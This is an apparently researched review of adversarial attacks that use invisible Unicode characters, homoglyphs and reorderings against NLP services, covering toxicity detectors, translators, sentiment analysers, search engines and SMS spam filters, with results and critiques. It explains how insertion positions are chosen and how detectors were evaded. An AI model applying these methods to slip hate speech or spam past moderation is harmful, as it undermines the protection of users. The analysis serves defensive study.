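| Recurrent, characters, unknown token | 7.57 | 12.53 | 21.34 |
| Recurrent, words, drops unknowns | 6.93 | 37.75 | 37.19 |
| Recurrent, words, unknown token | 6.25 | 37.29 | 36.62 |

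The attack worked best against the word-based recurrent networks. For the one that drops unknown words, the share of negative tweets labelled positive rose from 6.93% to 37.75%, an increase of roughly 23,000 tweets. As expected, one hidden character per word was enough, and Mask2 had no further effect. These two networks were also the most accurate classifiers on ordinary tweets, at over 84%, so anyone choosing a model by accuracy would have picked one of the two easiest to attack.

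Pajola and Conti conclude that models with an unknown token are generally more vulnerable. Their figures support this for the character-based networks, where Mask2 produced an error rate of 21.34% with the unknown token and 3.72% without it, but not for the word-based networks, which did about equally badly either way. The word-based result makes sense if the unknown token carries almost no sentiment, since replacing "hate" with it then loses nearly as much as deleting the word.

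The character-based network with an unknown token also behaved as the theory predicts. Its error rate rose with the number of placeholders, from 7.57% to 12.53% and then 21.34%.

The character-based linear classifier's error rate more than doubled under Mask2, even though it drops anything unfamiliar. The likely reason is that it forms runs of characters before it drops the unfamiliar ones. The word "hate" contains ten runs: four single letters, "ha", "at", "te", "hat", "ate" and "hate" itself. In `ha$te`, every run that crosses the middle contains the hidden character and matches nothing in the vocabulary, which leaves six. In `h$a$t$e`, only the four single letters are left, and these appear just as often in positive tweets. Dropping unknown characters protects a model only if the program does it before combining the characters into anything larger.

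The word-based linear classifier doesn't quite fit either, because Mask2 affected it more than Mask1 did. If a hidden character simply made a word unrecognisable, the two patterns would have had the same effect. Perhaps the program treated the hidden character as a word boundary. Mask1 would then split each word into two fragments, some of which might be in the vocabulary, while Mask2 would leave only single letters.

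No classifier labelled more than 38% of the altered tweets as positive. Pajola and Conti explain that a tweet's sentiment may come from a sequence of words rather than from individual negative ones, and their method altered only words the analyser rated as negative. A complaint such as "three hours on hold and nobody picked up" contains little for this method to alter. They also did not look for the most damaging positions for the hidden characters, so a more careful attacker might do better.

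The recurrent network that drops unknown characters labelled 5.27% of the original tweets positive, but only 3.72% of the altered ones. If the two sets differed only in their hidden characters, dropping those characters would leave the same text and the figures would be equal. Mask1 and Mask2 give identical results, which suggests that the network did drop the hidden characters and that the altered tweets differed from the originals in some other way. Pajola and Conti present this model as resistant and don't discuss the gap.

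The cause may be their procedure, which splits each tweet into tokens, alters the negative words and rejoins the tokens. This may change the spacing around punctuation, and an extra space before an exclamation mark would change a character-based network's input even after all the hidden characters were gone. If the spacing did change, the altered tweets given to the other five classifiers have the same problem, and a difference of a point or two anywhere in the table may be unrelated to hidden characters. The 31-point rise for the word-based network is far too large for spacing to explain.

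## The 2021 tests of twelve Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft services

Pajola and Conti built the six classifiers themselves, so they knew how each one split text and handled unfamiliar characters. They tested the commercial services next, but could only send an original text and an altered version, then compare the results.

The 2021 tests covered twelve services. Two were toxicity detectors, Google's Perspective and Microsoft's Content Moderator. Two were IBM tools, one that inferred the tone of a text and one that inferred the personality of its writer. The other eight were a sentiment analyser and a translator from each of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

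### Choosing the words to alter

Pajola and Conti took the texts from a public collection of tweets labelled hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and used the 1,430 hateful ones. As in the six-classifier test, their program altered only negative words. It found them by reducing each word to its stem and looking up the stem in VADER, an open-source sentiment analyser.

VADER found no negative words in 336 of the tweets, almost a quarter. Pajola and Conti dropped these and sent the remaining 1,094 to the services in three versions: original, Mask1 and Mask2.

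The 336 dropped tweets were in the hateful class, so they presumably contained slurs or hostile phrases that VADER does not recognise. Many of the other 1,094 tweets probably contain similar words alongside the negative ones VADER found, and the program would have left the unrecognised words intact. An attacker who altered every offensive word might have done more damage than these tests show.

Pajola and Conti leave unclear which characters their program inserted and how many Mask2 adds to a word. They identified 24 suitable characters and describe the inserted ones as random. If the program drew from all 24, a service that deletes only some of them would look partly resistant, and the published figures would not show which characters got through. The paper's definition of Mask2 puts three hidden characters in "hate", but Pajola and Conti's conference slides show five, as `$h$a$t$e$`. The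 extra two would make no difference to a service that looks up whole words.

Pajola and Conti first tested the altered tweets on VADER, which is not one of the twelve services. The median negativity score fell from 0.35 to 0 with both patterns. This confirms that the program worked, but it is not independent evidence of a weakness, because they had used VADER to choose the words to alter, leaving no negative words that it could recognise.

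### Sentiment and toxicity scores

Six of the services return a score between 0 and 1. The table gives the median of the 1,094 scores for each version of the tweets.

| Service | Score | Original | Mask1 | Mask2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | Offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | Negativity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
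| Google Cloud Natural Language | Negativity | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | Negativity | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | Negativity | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Microsoft's sentiment analyser did worst. Its median score fell from 0.95 to 0.24 with Mask1, which puts one hidden character in each negative word, and to 0.05 with Mask2. A company using the service to find hostile messages would have missed most of the altered tweets at any reasonable setting. IBM's analyser did better against Mask1, with a median of 0.56, but not against Mask2.

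Google's analyser dropped to 0.20 with either pattern. A service that looks up whole words would behave this way.

Amazon Comprehend's median did not change. The simplest explanation is that the service removed hidden characters before its model processed the text. If so, Amazon did not do this for all its services, since its translator reacted to Mask2.

The tests did not include a fourth version of the tweets with the negative words deleted, which would have shown how far each score could fall if the service missed those words completely. Without this comparison, Perspective's small drop has two possible explanations. The detector may still have recognised the altered words, which would mean that it resists hidden characters. Or it may have missed them and found enough abuse in the rest of the tweet, which would mean only that the program altered too few words.

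Pajola and Conti also sent only hateful tweets, so the tests do not show how hidden characters affect the scores of harmless ones. A detector that treats unfamiliar tokens as slightly suspicious might give harmless tweets higher scores when they contain these characters, which would matter to people whose scripts need them.

### Translations into Italian

The four translators turned the tweets from English into Italian. Pajola and Conti had no human translations to use as a standard, so they used BLEU to measure how similar each service's translation of the altered tweet was to its translation of the original. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the hidden characters did not change the translation.

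| Service | Mask1 | Mask2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Translate | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| IBM Watson Language Translator | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Google Translation | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tweets are short, so BLEU again exaggerates the damage. Suppose a translation has ten words and the hidden characters change one in the middle. Nine of the ten words still match, as do seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight runs of three and three of the seven runs of four. BLEU combines these four fractions:

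(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

Google's median with Mask1 was 0.63, so the translation of a typical altered tweet may have differed by only one or two words. Changing one word in a twenty-word translation gives about 0.86, close to Amazon's median with Mask2.

However, the program altered only negative words, so the words that changed were probably the ones that made the tweet hateful. BLEU counts every word equally, so losing a verb such as "kill" lowers the score no more than losing "the". A moderator could therefore miss a threat in a translation that scored 0.86.

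A low BLEU score can also be harmless. Pajola and Conti suggest that the translators may copy unknown words into their output. If so, an Italian moderator would see an ordinary-looking English "hate" in an Italian sentence. The score would drop, but many moderators would understand the word, and the rest could look it up.

The program may also have changed the spacing, as it perhaps did in the six-classifier test. This cannot have mattered much for Amazon and IBM, whose medians of 1.00 with Mask1 mean that at least half of the tweets produced the same translation as before. It could explain a little of the change at Google and Microsoft, but checking this would require a test that split and rejoined the tweets without adding hidden characters.

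All four translators did worse with Mask2 than with Mask1. Pajola and Conti take this as a sign that the translators might process text as characters, though they say they cannot explain why only two of the four withstood Mask1. Subword tokenizers, which are not among the four designs they consider, could also explain the difference. Mask1's single hidden character splits a word into two pieces that may still be useful to the model, while Mask2 leaves only single letters.

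### The threat that became "I love you"

In the study's best-known result, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into "ti voglio bene". This demonstration was on Google's public website, separate from the 1,094 tweets, and used more hidden characters than either tested pattern.

The website's character counter gave 31 for the sentence, which has 16 visible characters, including spaces, so the text contained 15 hidden ones. Mask2 would have added three to "kill", for a total of 19. Even if the program had treated every word as negative, Mask2 would have added only nine, for a total of 25. Sixteen characters have 15 gaps between them, so there was probably one hidden character in every gap, including those on either side of each space.

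In the Italian phrase, "ti" means "you" and "voglio" means "I want", so the translation kept most of "I wanna … you" and lost "kill". Perhaps Google Translate matched the structure of the sentence and filled the gap with the most common Italian phrase of that structure. This is a guess, but it would explain how a damaged input produced such a fluent sentence.

Pajola and Conti do not report how often an altered tweet changed from hostile to friendly, and this cannot be determined from BLEU scores. The example shows that such a reversal was possible, but nothing in the study suggests it was common.

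The effect of a mistranslation also depends on who reads it. One that misleads a moderator helps the attacker. But Pajola and Conti also describe a victim who translates a hateful message to understand it. The error protects this victim, who reads a declaration of affection instead of a threat. The same happens when a browser such as Chrome translates a web page automatically.

### Tone and personality

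IBM's Tone Analyzer returned a list of the tones it found in a text, such as emotions. Pajola and Conti compared the list for each original tweet, A, with the list for its altered version, B, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = number of tones in both lists / number of tones in either list

If the tool detected anger and sadness in the original tweet but only anger in the altered one, the similarity is 1/2. Pajola and Conti left out 322 tweets in which the tool detected no tone. For the rest, the median similarity was 0.5 with Mask1 and 0.33 with Mask2. About 40% of the tweets were unaffected, perhaps because their tone did not depend on the words the program altered.

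The other IBM tool, Personality Insights, rated writers on five personality traits. Pajola and Conti gave it each version of the whole collection as if one person had written it. Mask1 changed the ratings for openness and conscientiousness, and Mask2 pushed all five ratings close to zero.

This is the weakest of the twelve tests. It produced only one personality profile for each version of the collection, so it can't show how much the ratings vary between sets of tweets. The tweets also didn't come from a single person, so there was no real personality to check the ratings against. A better test would have used the posts of many individual people, since the attacker Pajola and Conti have in mind is one person who wants to hide their own personality.

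### Eleven out of twelve

Pajola and Conti conclude that eleven of the twelve services were vulnerable, all except Amazon Comprehend. They say that three of the eleven, Perspective, Content Moderator and Amazon Translate, resisted the attack well. The other eight were heavily affected: IBM's tone and personality tools, and the sentiment analysers and translators of Google, IBM and Microsoft.

The figure of eleven reflects Pajola and Conti's broad definition of a successful attack. For services that returned scores, any change in the distribution counted. They set no minimum size and ran no statistical test, so even a shift of 0.01 would have counted. For Personality Insights, a change in any one of the five dimensions counted. They also set no exact boundary between weak and heavy effects, though the gap is wide in most cases. For example, Microsoft's sentiment score fell by 0.90 with Mask2,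 and Perspective's toxicity score fell by 0.12.

The more informative figure, eight, supports the claim that hidden characters could seriously disrupt many commercial language services at the time. None of the eight was a toxicity detector, so the figure is not evidence that hidden characters could get hate speech past moderation.

### What the toxicity scores would have meant on a website

Rieder and Skop (2021) point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that Perspective's score is a probability, not a measure of how severe the abuse is. A score of 0.84 therefore still means readers would very probably object to the comment.

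Coral is a commenting system for news sites whose users have included *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, according to Rieder and Skop. Coral's *Toxic Comments* gives a default threshold of 0.8 for Perspective's score. If a comment scored higher, the software warned its author and let them rewrite it. If the new version also scored above 0.8, the software withheld it and sent it to a moderator.

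With that threshold, the median tweet would have set off the warning in all three versions, with scores of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.83, so at least half of the altered tweets would still have been caught. Their writers would also have learned from the warning that the hidden characters had not worked.

A threshold of 0.9 would have caught the median original tweet but missed the median altered tweet, whichever pattern the attacker used. At the same threshold, Content Moderator would have caught the median Mask1 tweet, which scored 0.97, but missed the median Mask2 tweet, which scored 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, it would have caught both.

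None of this gives an evasion rate, which is the share of tweets that scored above the threshold before the change and below it afterwards. The medians for Perspective are compatible with any evasion rate from 0 to 100% at a threshold of 0.9, and from 0 to about 50% at 0.8. A median of 0.95 guarantees only that about half of the original tweets scored at least 0.95. The other half might already have scored below 0.9, and if these were the same tweets that scored below 0.9 after the change, no tweet crossed that threshold. Or every original tweet might have scored above 0.9 and every altered tweet below it.

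Pajola and Conti had the individual scores and plotted their distributions, so they could have calculated the rate for any threshold, but they do not report one.

Some websites also use a low threshold. Rieder and Skop describe tools that publish comments without human review if they score below a certain level, and a moderation tool developed with *The New York Times* that lets staff deal with a group of low-scoring comments at once. A score of 0.83 is far too high for an abusive comment to benefit from either arrangement.

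Visible misspellings seem to have worked better against Perspective, with an average drop of 0.22 in the 2018 test by Gröndahl and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the phrases and the version of Perspective may have differed, but it suggests that the hidden characters, as Pajola and Conti used them, were invisible but somewhat less effective.

The researchers attribute the small drop to having selected negative words, while the detectors look for toxic ones. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, especially since VADER found nothing negative in 336 of the hateful tweets. They also say that combining hidden characters with other techniques could seriously damage these services.

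### Did the detectors work with characters?

Another explanation Pajola and Conti offer for the two toxicity detectors' resistance is that both split text into characters instead of words. They consider this reasonable because such services must handle the misspellings and slang in online comments. They also suggest that the detectors may discard anything they do not recognise.

Perspective's scores do not fit this explanation well. Mask1 lowered the median from 0.95 to 0.84, and Mask2 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.83. If Perspective had split text into characters and discarded the unknown ones, the altered tweets would have matched the originals and the median would not have changed. If it had replaced the unknown characters with an unknown token, Mask2 should have lowered the median clearly more than Mask1 did. The word-based networks that Pajola and Conti built showed the same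 pattern as Perspective.

The available information about Perspective at the time also suggests that it processed text as words. Rieder and Skop report that its production version used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers. The latest version of the main toxicity model they found dated from August 2018, though they note that Google no longer made recent updates public. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) describe English toxicity models that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, built with a vocabulary of 200,000 subwords. They do not say whether Perspective used those models, but nothing in their work suggests that it used a character-based detector.

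The guess was probably wrong for Perspective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that fits the guess, since it has no fixed vocabulary and works directly with bytes. But Jigsaw launched it on December 9, 2021, after Pajola and Conti had done their tests, and only for ten additional languages. English, the language of the tweets, stayed on its existing model. The drop was most likely small because the program left too many toxic words unaltered.

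Lees and colleagues planned to move the other languages to the new model over time, so English comments may since have moved to it. It is hard to predict how that model would handle hidden characters. The model begins by combining neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four. The four bytes of "hate" can fit into a single block, but `ha$te` takes seven bytes, so no block can contain all four letters. Later layers can still combine the letters, but only a test would show how reliably.

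Lees and colleagues tested visible changes. They replaced random letters in English comments with substitutes that people can still read, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and sometimes removed vowels. They measured how well each model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. All the models did about equally well on the unaltered comments and got worse as the share of altered letters rose to 50%. The byte-level model did better than the older Perspective at every level of alteration. This is encouraging, since zero-width characters also interrupt words, as "@" does in "h@te". But "@" is a common substitute for "a" in real comments and may have appeared often in the model's training data, which is less likely for a zero-width space in the middle of "hate".

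The evidence cannot show what kind of model Content Moderator used. Its median fell slightly with Mask1 and more with Mask2, as expected from a character-based model with an unknown token. However, Pajola and Conti had switched on its autocorrect option, which corrects mistakes in a text before analysis. Autocorrect might repair a word with one stray character (Mask1) but fail on a word with one in every gap (Mask2), which would produce the same pattern with any model. Content Moderator also had a built-in list of terms, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. A second run with autocorrect switched off would have separated the effect of the correction from that of the detector.

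### What has happened to the services

Pajola and Conti informed all four companies of the attack when they submitted their paper. They do not report any reply or say whether any company changed its service as a result.

At least four of the twelve services, including both toxicity detectors, have closed or are about to. Perspective API stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and closes on December 31, with no migration support. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on March 15, 2027. According to Microsoft, its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has no built-in list of terms and relies on language models, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to how it would perform.

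IBM's Tone Analyzer is also no longer available. *Deprecated and discontinued features*, a customer document from BMC, a software company that had built the tool into its products, gives February 24, 2023 as the last day of use. Pajola and Conti's link for Personality Insights now leads to IBM's page for Natural Language Understanding, which suggests that IBM has withdrawn the personality tool. IBM still offers Natural Language Understanding, the sentiment analyser whose median fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

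A service may have changed its model while keeping its name. Rieder and Skop note that providers can change a web service's software without interrupting it, so customers may not notice. Pajola and Conti do not give version numbers for the models they tested, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of their tests on the services that remain. It is therefore unclear whether a hidden character can still make Microsoft's sentiment analyser rate a hateful tweet as harmless, or whether the analyser now deletes all such characters.

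## Choosing where to insert by automated search

Pajola and Conti decided in advance to insert hidden characters into every word that a sentiment analyser rated as negative. This works for insults, but an attacker who wants to spoil the translation of a contract or a news report has no equivalent set of words to target. In *Bad Characters*, also from 2021, Boucher and colleagues used a program to find damaging positions by trial and error, based only on the target model's outputs.

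### Four kinds of hidden change

Inserting zero-width characters was one of four kinds of change that the program could make. The characters came from a set that included the zero-width space, the non-joiner and the joiner. A homoglyph change replaces a letter with a lookalike, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one. A reordering stores letters in the wrong order and adds invisible direction controls that make them display in the right order. These controls exist for mixing scripts such as Hebrew and English. A deletion adds a letter followed by a backspace character, which removes the letter from the screen but not from the stored text.

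According to *Bad Characters*, a single hidden change can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three can break most models. This claim covers all four kinds of change together, and the results for zero-width characters alone are weaker. The four kinds are also hard to compare fairly, because Boucher and colleagues set a budget of zero to five changes per text without accounting for the size of each change. A reordering adds ten characters and a zero-width insertion adds one, so five changes can add anywhere from five to fifty characters.

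Researchers still test some of these attacks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, for instance, tried zero-width characters and homoglyphs on spam filters in 2026.

### How the search works

Suppose the budget is two zero-width characters. A candidate is then a pair of positions in the text, with a choice of character for each. The program starts with 32 random candidates, sends the model the text that each one produces, and scores the candidates by how far they move the output. For a translator T, an original text x and an altered text x′, the score is:

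score = d(T(x), T(x′))

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one translation into the other.

The program then creates new candidates by combining existing ones. It treats positions as numbers and shifts a position from one candidate by a fraction of the difference between the positions in two others. If the three positions are 5, 12 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the new position is 5 + ½ × (12 − 8) = 7. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it scores at least as well. This method, called differential evolution, needs no access to the model's internals. Boucher and colleagues ran it for at most ten rounds.

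Ten rounds with 32 candidates take about 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 queries for each text. Pajola and Conti's rule needs no queries, which suits someone posting a single comment on a website. The search is more practical against a paid translation service that answers any customer, or a copy of a model that the attacker runs privately. Even then, altering one sentence for translation took an average of 432 seconds on the computers Boucher and colleagues used.

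With automated search, the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter. *Fact-Saboteurs* used the same kind of search against fact-checking systems, and the search often altered names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on most.

It is less clear how much the search improves on random insertion. Boucher (2024) reports in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, that the first or second random attempt usually achieved the attacker's goal, particularly against classifiers. This observation is informal, covers all four kinds of change, and has no success rate attached. If it holds for zero-width characters, an attacker could get most of the benefit of the search with a handful of queries.

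The budget helps measure the attack but does not really limit it, since a sixth zero-width character is as hard to see as the first. Boucher and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because a search with more candidates or more rounds would probably find more damaging changes.

### Translation

Boucher and colleagues ran their main translation test on 500 sentences, using an open English–French model from Facebook. They compared each translation with a human one using BLEU, and scores fell as they added more zero-width characters.

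In one example, the model correctly translated "The technology is there to do it" as "La technologie est là pour le faire". After the program inserted a few hidden characters, including one that split `te$chnology`, the model returned "La chnologie de l'environnement est la chnologie de l'environnement à l'environnement". It dropped the "te", turned the rest of the word into a French-looking non-word, and added "environment", which is not in the original.

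With five insertions, the sentence about "my father" came out as little more than the French word "Et" repeated dozens of times. A moderator would see at once that something had gone wrong with this translation. The scoring method encourages such results because it uses Levenshtein distance, which is high for any large change in the output, whether or not the change would mislead a reader. An attacker who wants a threat to pass as a friendly message would need a different scoring method.

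The program can also search for a particular output by minimising the distance between the translation and a sentence the attacker has chosen. Boucher and colleagues describe this option but measured its success only on classifiers.

### Judging whether sentences agree

Facebook's RoBERTa model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five zero-width spaces had already made it miss a contradiction. In a test on 500 examples, a single hidden change reduced its accuracy significantly. With up to ten changes allowed, each of the four kinds of hidden change worked about as well as earlier visible attacks, including TextBugger.

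Boucher and colleagues then tried to force a particular answer. They took 100 examples and aimed for each of the three labels in turn. With five changes, they got the label they wanted in up to 80.0% of cases. One of the three labels is always the model's original answer, so a third of these attempts would have succeeded with no change at all. If all of those still succeeded, the success rate for the other two labels was about 70%:

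(80.0 − 33.3) / 66.7 ≈ 0.70

This is the best result among the four kinds of change, and it may not come from zero-width characters. Still, it shows that an attacker who can query a classifier repeatedly may be able to choose which wrong answer it gives, something Pajola and Conti's fixed rule does not allow.

The attacker doesn't need to see the model's confidence scores. When Boucher and colleagues gave the search program only the predicted label, the best success rate was 79.6%. Hiding the scores therefore gives a service little protection.

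### Perspective

To test Google's Perspective, Boucher and colleagues altered 50 comments that people had labelled toxic, taken from discussions among Wikipedia editors. They measured the share that Perspective still classified as toxic. That share is closer to a real evasion rate than Pajola and Conti's median scores, although it would be different on a website with another threshold.

They published the results as curves and did not give figures for zero-width characters in the text. Their summary is ambiguous because it lists "toxic content" models among those that these characters did not affect, without separating Perspective from the IBM detector they also tested. However, Boucher's thesis says that most of the eight models were vulnerable to all four kinds of change. Three of the other models resisted zero-width characters, so if Perspective had also resisted them, only half of the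 eight would have been vulnerable to all four. Zero-width characters therefore probably had some effect on Perspective, but how much is uncertain.

With 50 comments, even an exact percentage would be a rough estimate. If half had got past the detector, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

The thesis also reports that the program lowered the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. It did so with deletions, so the result is not evidence about zero-width characters.

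### Models that zero-width characters did not affect

Zero-width characters had no effect on three of the five open models. Boucher and colleagues tested one of these, a toxicity classifier published by IBM, on 250 toxic sentences. They tested the other two on 500 texts each. One was a version of BERT that finds names of people, places and organisations, and the other was a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that identifies emotions.

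The tokenizers probably discarded the characters. If so, every candidate gave the model the same input and got the same score, so the search could not have found a better one, even with more queries or a larger budget.

The same three models were vulnerable to other hidden changes, which reduced the IBM classifier's performance by up to 75%. When the program was set to produce a particular label, it succeeded in up to 90.2% of cases with the name finder and 79.2% with the emotion classifier. The success criterion for the name finder was lenient, because an attempt counted if even one token received the intended label.

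A tokenizer that discards invisible characters can't undo these other changes. Removing a backspace character leaves the extra letter before it in the text, and removing direction controls leaves the letters in the wrong order. A homoglyph is an ordinary letter from another alphabet, so the tokenizer doesn't discard it.

Zero-width characters seem to have affected only five of the eight models tested in *Bad Characters*. The paper states that every model was vulnerable, which is true of the four kinds of attack taken together. The negative results are better supported than the commercial ones because they come from hundreds of texts per model rather than 50 or 20.

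### Two commercial translators

Boucher and colleagues tested Google Translate and Microsoft's translator on 20 sentences each. They kept every sentence under 50 characters to limit carbon emissions and the load on the services. Because they had to pay for the queries, they used few sentences and ran at most three rounds of the search. With 32 candidates, three rounds would still take about 128 queries for each altered text.

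Translation quality fell on both services as the number of zero-width characters rose. The scores cannot be compared with Pajola and Conti's because Boucher and colleagues translated into French instead of Italian and scored the results against human translations instead of the service's own translation of the unaltered text.

Boucher and colleagues then sent each service the texts that the program had altered for the other. These texts damaged the translations there too, and the researchers conclude that such attacks can transfer between models. An attacker might run the search on one service and use the altered texts on another that never received the search queries.

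Twenty short sentences are a small basis for this conclusion, and the test did not include randomly altered texts for comparison. In Pajola and Conti's tests, which used no search, Google's and Microsoft's translators were the two that reacted to a single hidden character per negative word, so perhaps almost any insertion would have damaged the output of both. The cross-test shows that one altered text can harm the output of two services, but not that the positions chosen for one were especially effective on the other.

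### Slowing a model down

An attacker can also use hidden characters to slow a model down. The program then scores candidates by processing time instead of by the change in the output. Researchers call a text designed to waste computation a sponge example.

Boucher and colleagues tried this on Facebook's translation model with 500 sentences and reported that the attacks made the model take at least twice as long. The largest delays by far came from reorderings, perhaps partly because each one adds ten characters. Zero-width characters give the model more tokens to process, and they may also cause long, repetitive translations, which take longer to produce.

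Many such requests at once might slow down a commercial service for everyone, but this has not been shown. Boucher and colleagues measured delays only on a model they ran themselves. An earlier method that put Chinese characters into Russian text caused longer delays, but anyone reading the text would notice the characters.

### Search engines

Search engines match the words in a query against an index of web pages, so a hidden character in either can prevent a match. During the original research, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. Boucher reports that the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners added returned none, before the researchers told Google about the problem.

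That phrase has 19 visible characters, so the query contained about 13 hidden characters for each visible one. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) ran more realistic tests in *Boosting Big Brother*. They published copies of 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English, with a hidden character between every two neighbouring characters. They then searched for each article's ordinary title among the copies altered in the same way and checked whether the article appeared on the first page of results.

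In a separate test on the whole web, they inserted up to nine hidden characters at random positions in 100 questions. They measured disruption as the share of the original results that disappeared:

disruption = 1 − (results found by both queries / results found by the original query)

| Search engine | Hidden character | Altered articles missing from the first page | Disruption with nine insertions |
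|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Zero-width space | 100% | 68% |
| Google | Non-joiner | 1% | 21% |
| Google | Joiner | 2% | 2% |
| Bing | Zero-width space | 100% | 87% |
| Bing | Non-joiner | 100% | 61% |
| Bing | Joiner | 100% | 86% |

By then Google handled joiners well and non-joiners almost as well. This fits the Unicode Consortium's advice that search software should normally ignore both. The zero-width space officially marks a possible word boundary, which may be why Google treated it differently. Bing appeared to have no protection against any of the three characters. Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that organisations can run on their own documents, also failed to find the altered articles.

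*Bad Characters* gives the example of a dishonest firm that puts hidden characters into its financial filings so that analysts' search software misses the damaging passages. The filings would still look complete to anyone who read them in full.

*Boosting Big Brother* describes a more elaborate deception. Someone promoting an unproven drug sets up several websites that praise it, puts the same hidden characters into the drug's name on all of them, and then posts the altered name on social media. A reader who copies it into a search engine finds only the promoter's websites and concludes that everyone agrees the drug works. Anyone who types the name instead is unaffected.

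In tests of this idea on Bing, searching for an altered title found the matching altered article 87% of the time with zero-width spaces, 93% with non-joiners and 73% with joiners. On Google the figures were between 34% and 45%, close to the 39% for unaltered titles and articles. These searches covered only the researchers' own site, so they do not show how often a promoter's pages would top the results of a web-wide search.

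Zero-width characters changed between 18% and 37% of the sources cited by the chatbots that Microsoft and Google had added to their search products, while homoglyphs and reorderings changed at least 93%.

### How the companies responded

Boucher and colleagues told the companies about the weaknesses and suggested defences. More than two years later, Boucher found that almost nothing had changed except Google Translate, which appeared to have become resistant to invisible characters and homoglyphs, though not to direction controls. Google Translate was also one of the twelve services Pajola and Conti tested, so their results for it, including the threat that became "I love you", are probably out of date.

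Boucher suggests several reasons for the slow response. Retraining a large model takes time and money, and companies may not have decided whether their security staff or their machine-learning staff should fix such a problem. Zero-width characters in most English text don't require retraining, since a service can delete them before they reach the model, so uncertainty about who is responsible seems a better explanation. The researchers did not use the companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws, because they doubted the programmes would accept a flaw in a language model.

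## Spam filters and detectors of AI-written text

The 2021 tests did not cover the spam filters in phone messaging apps or the detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, both of which many people now encounter. Researchers tested both with zero-width characters in 2026. The spam filters failed in the expected way, by missing spam, but some of the AI-text detectors flagged nearly all human-written text as AI-written.

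### Text-message spam

Spammers had been putting hidden characters in emails since at least 2018. In September 2026, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reported tests of the same trick in text messages. The researchers tested three apps that filter spam on the phone itself: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone. They sent the messages from a new SIM card, which no blacklist would include, and checked by hand whether each app marked them as spam. They also tested seven spam classifiers that others had published on Hugging Face.

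The hidden characters were inserted using code released by Boucher and colleagues. The table gives the share of spam that each system caught.

| System | Unaltered spam | With hidden characters |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 42.6% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 45.2% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| maria_roberta | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| mrm8488_bert | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| wesley_bert | 85.2% | 65.6% |
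| sureshs_distilbert | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| satish860_sms | 96.4% | 88.3% |
| ngadou_bert | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| maria_distilbert | 97.7% | 91.3% |

All three apps missed more than half of the altered spam. These figures are enough to calculate a minimum evasion rate, unlike the 2021 medians for toxicity detectors. Mezo's detection rate fell by 47 percentage points from about 90%, so at least about 52% of the messages it had caught before alteration now got through. For SMS Shield and VeroSMS, the minimum is about 42%.

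Putting an ordinary space inside common spam words weakened the filters nearly as much as hidden characters did. Mezo caught 47.3% of the messages with added spaces, SMS Shield 51.4% and VeroSMS 54.8%. Detection rates with hidden characters were only five to nine points lower, so their main advantage for a spammer is that the message still looks normal.

The figures for the downloaded classifiers are harder to trust than those for the apps. The researchers say they drew the attack messages at random from their test set, but maria_roberta caught 99.7% of those messages and only 68% of the spam in the whole set. Chance cannot explain such a large gap in a sample of 300. The apps' results on the two sets are much closer.

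The SMS study's results conflict with an earlier finding by Boucher and colleagues that zero-width characters had no effect on two models from the BERT family, probably because the tokenizer deleted them. In the SMS study, the five downloaded models with BERT or DistilBERT in their names lost between 3.5 and 22.7 points. If their tokenizers had deleted every hidden character, they should have lost nothing. The study does not explain the drop, but the researchers may have used characters that the tokenizers keep, or software that skips the deletion.

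The researchers also trained seven classifiers. The three that relied on word counts caught between 62% and 77% of the spam without hidden characters, and between 6.6% and 13.3% with them. Their preprocessing kept only words made up entirely of letters, so it probably discarded any word containing a hidden character. Homoglyphs lowered detection to exactly the same three rates, which suggests that both attacks worked by making the words unrecognisable.

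### Delivery to real phones

The researchers sent ten messages for each type of attack to a Samsung phone and an iPhone, over SMS and RCS, to check that hidden characters survive delivery. Zero-width characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, but reorderings failed because the sending app corrupted the direction controls while the message was being written.

This check used one SIM card in one country, and another operator might strip the characters. Operators also look for suspicious senders and unusual volumes of traffic, which hidden characters do not disguise. The tests measured only how well the phone apps classified messages by their content.

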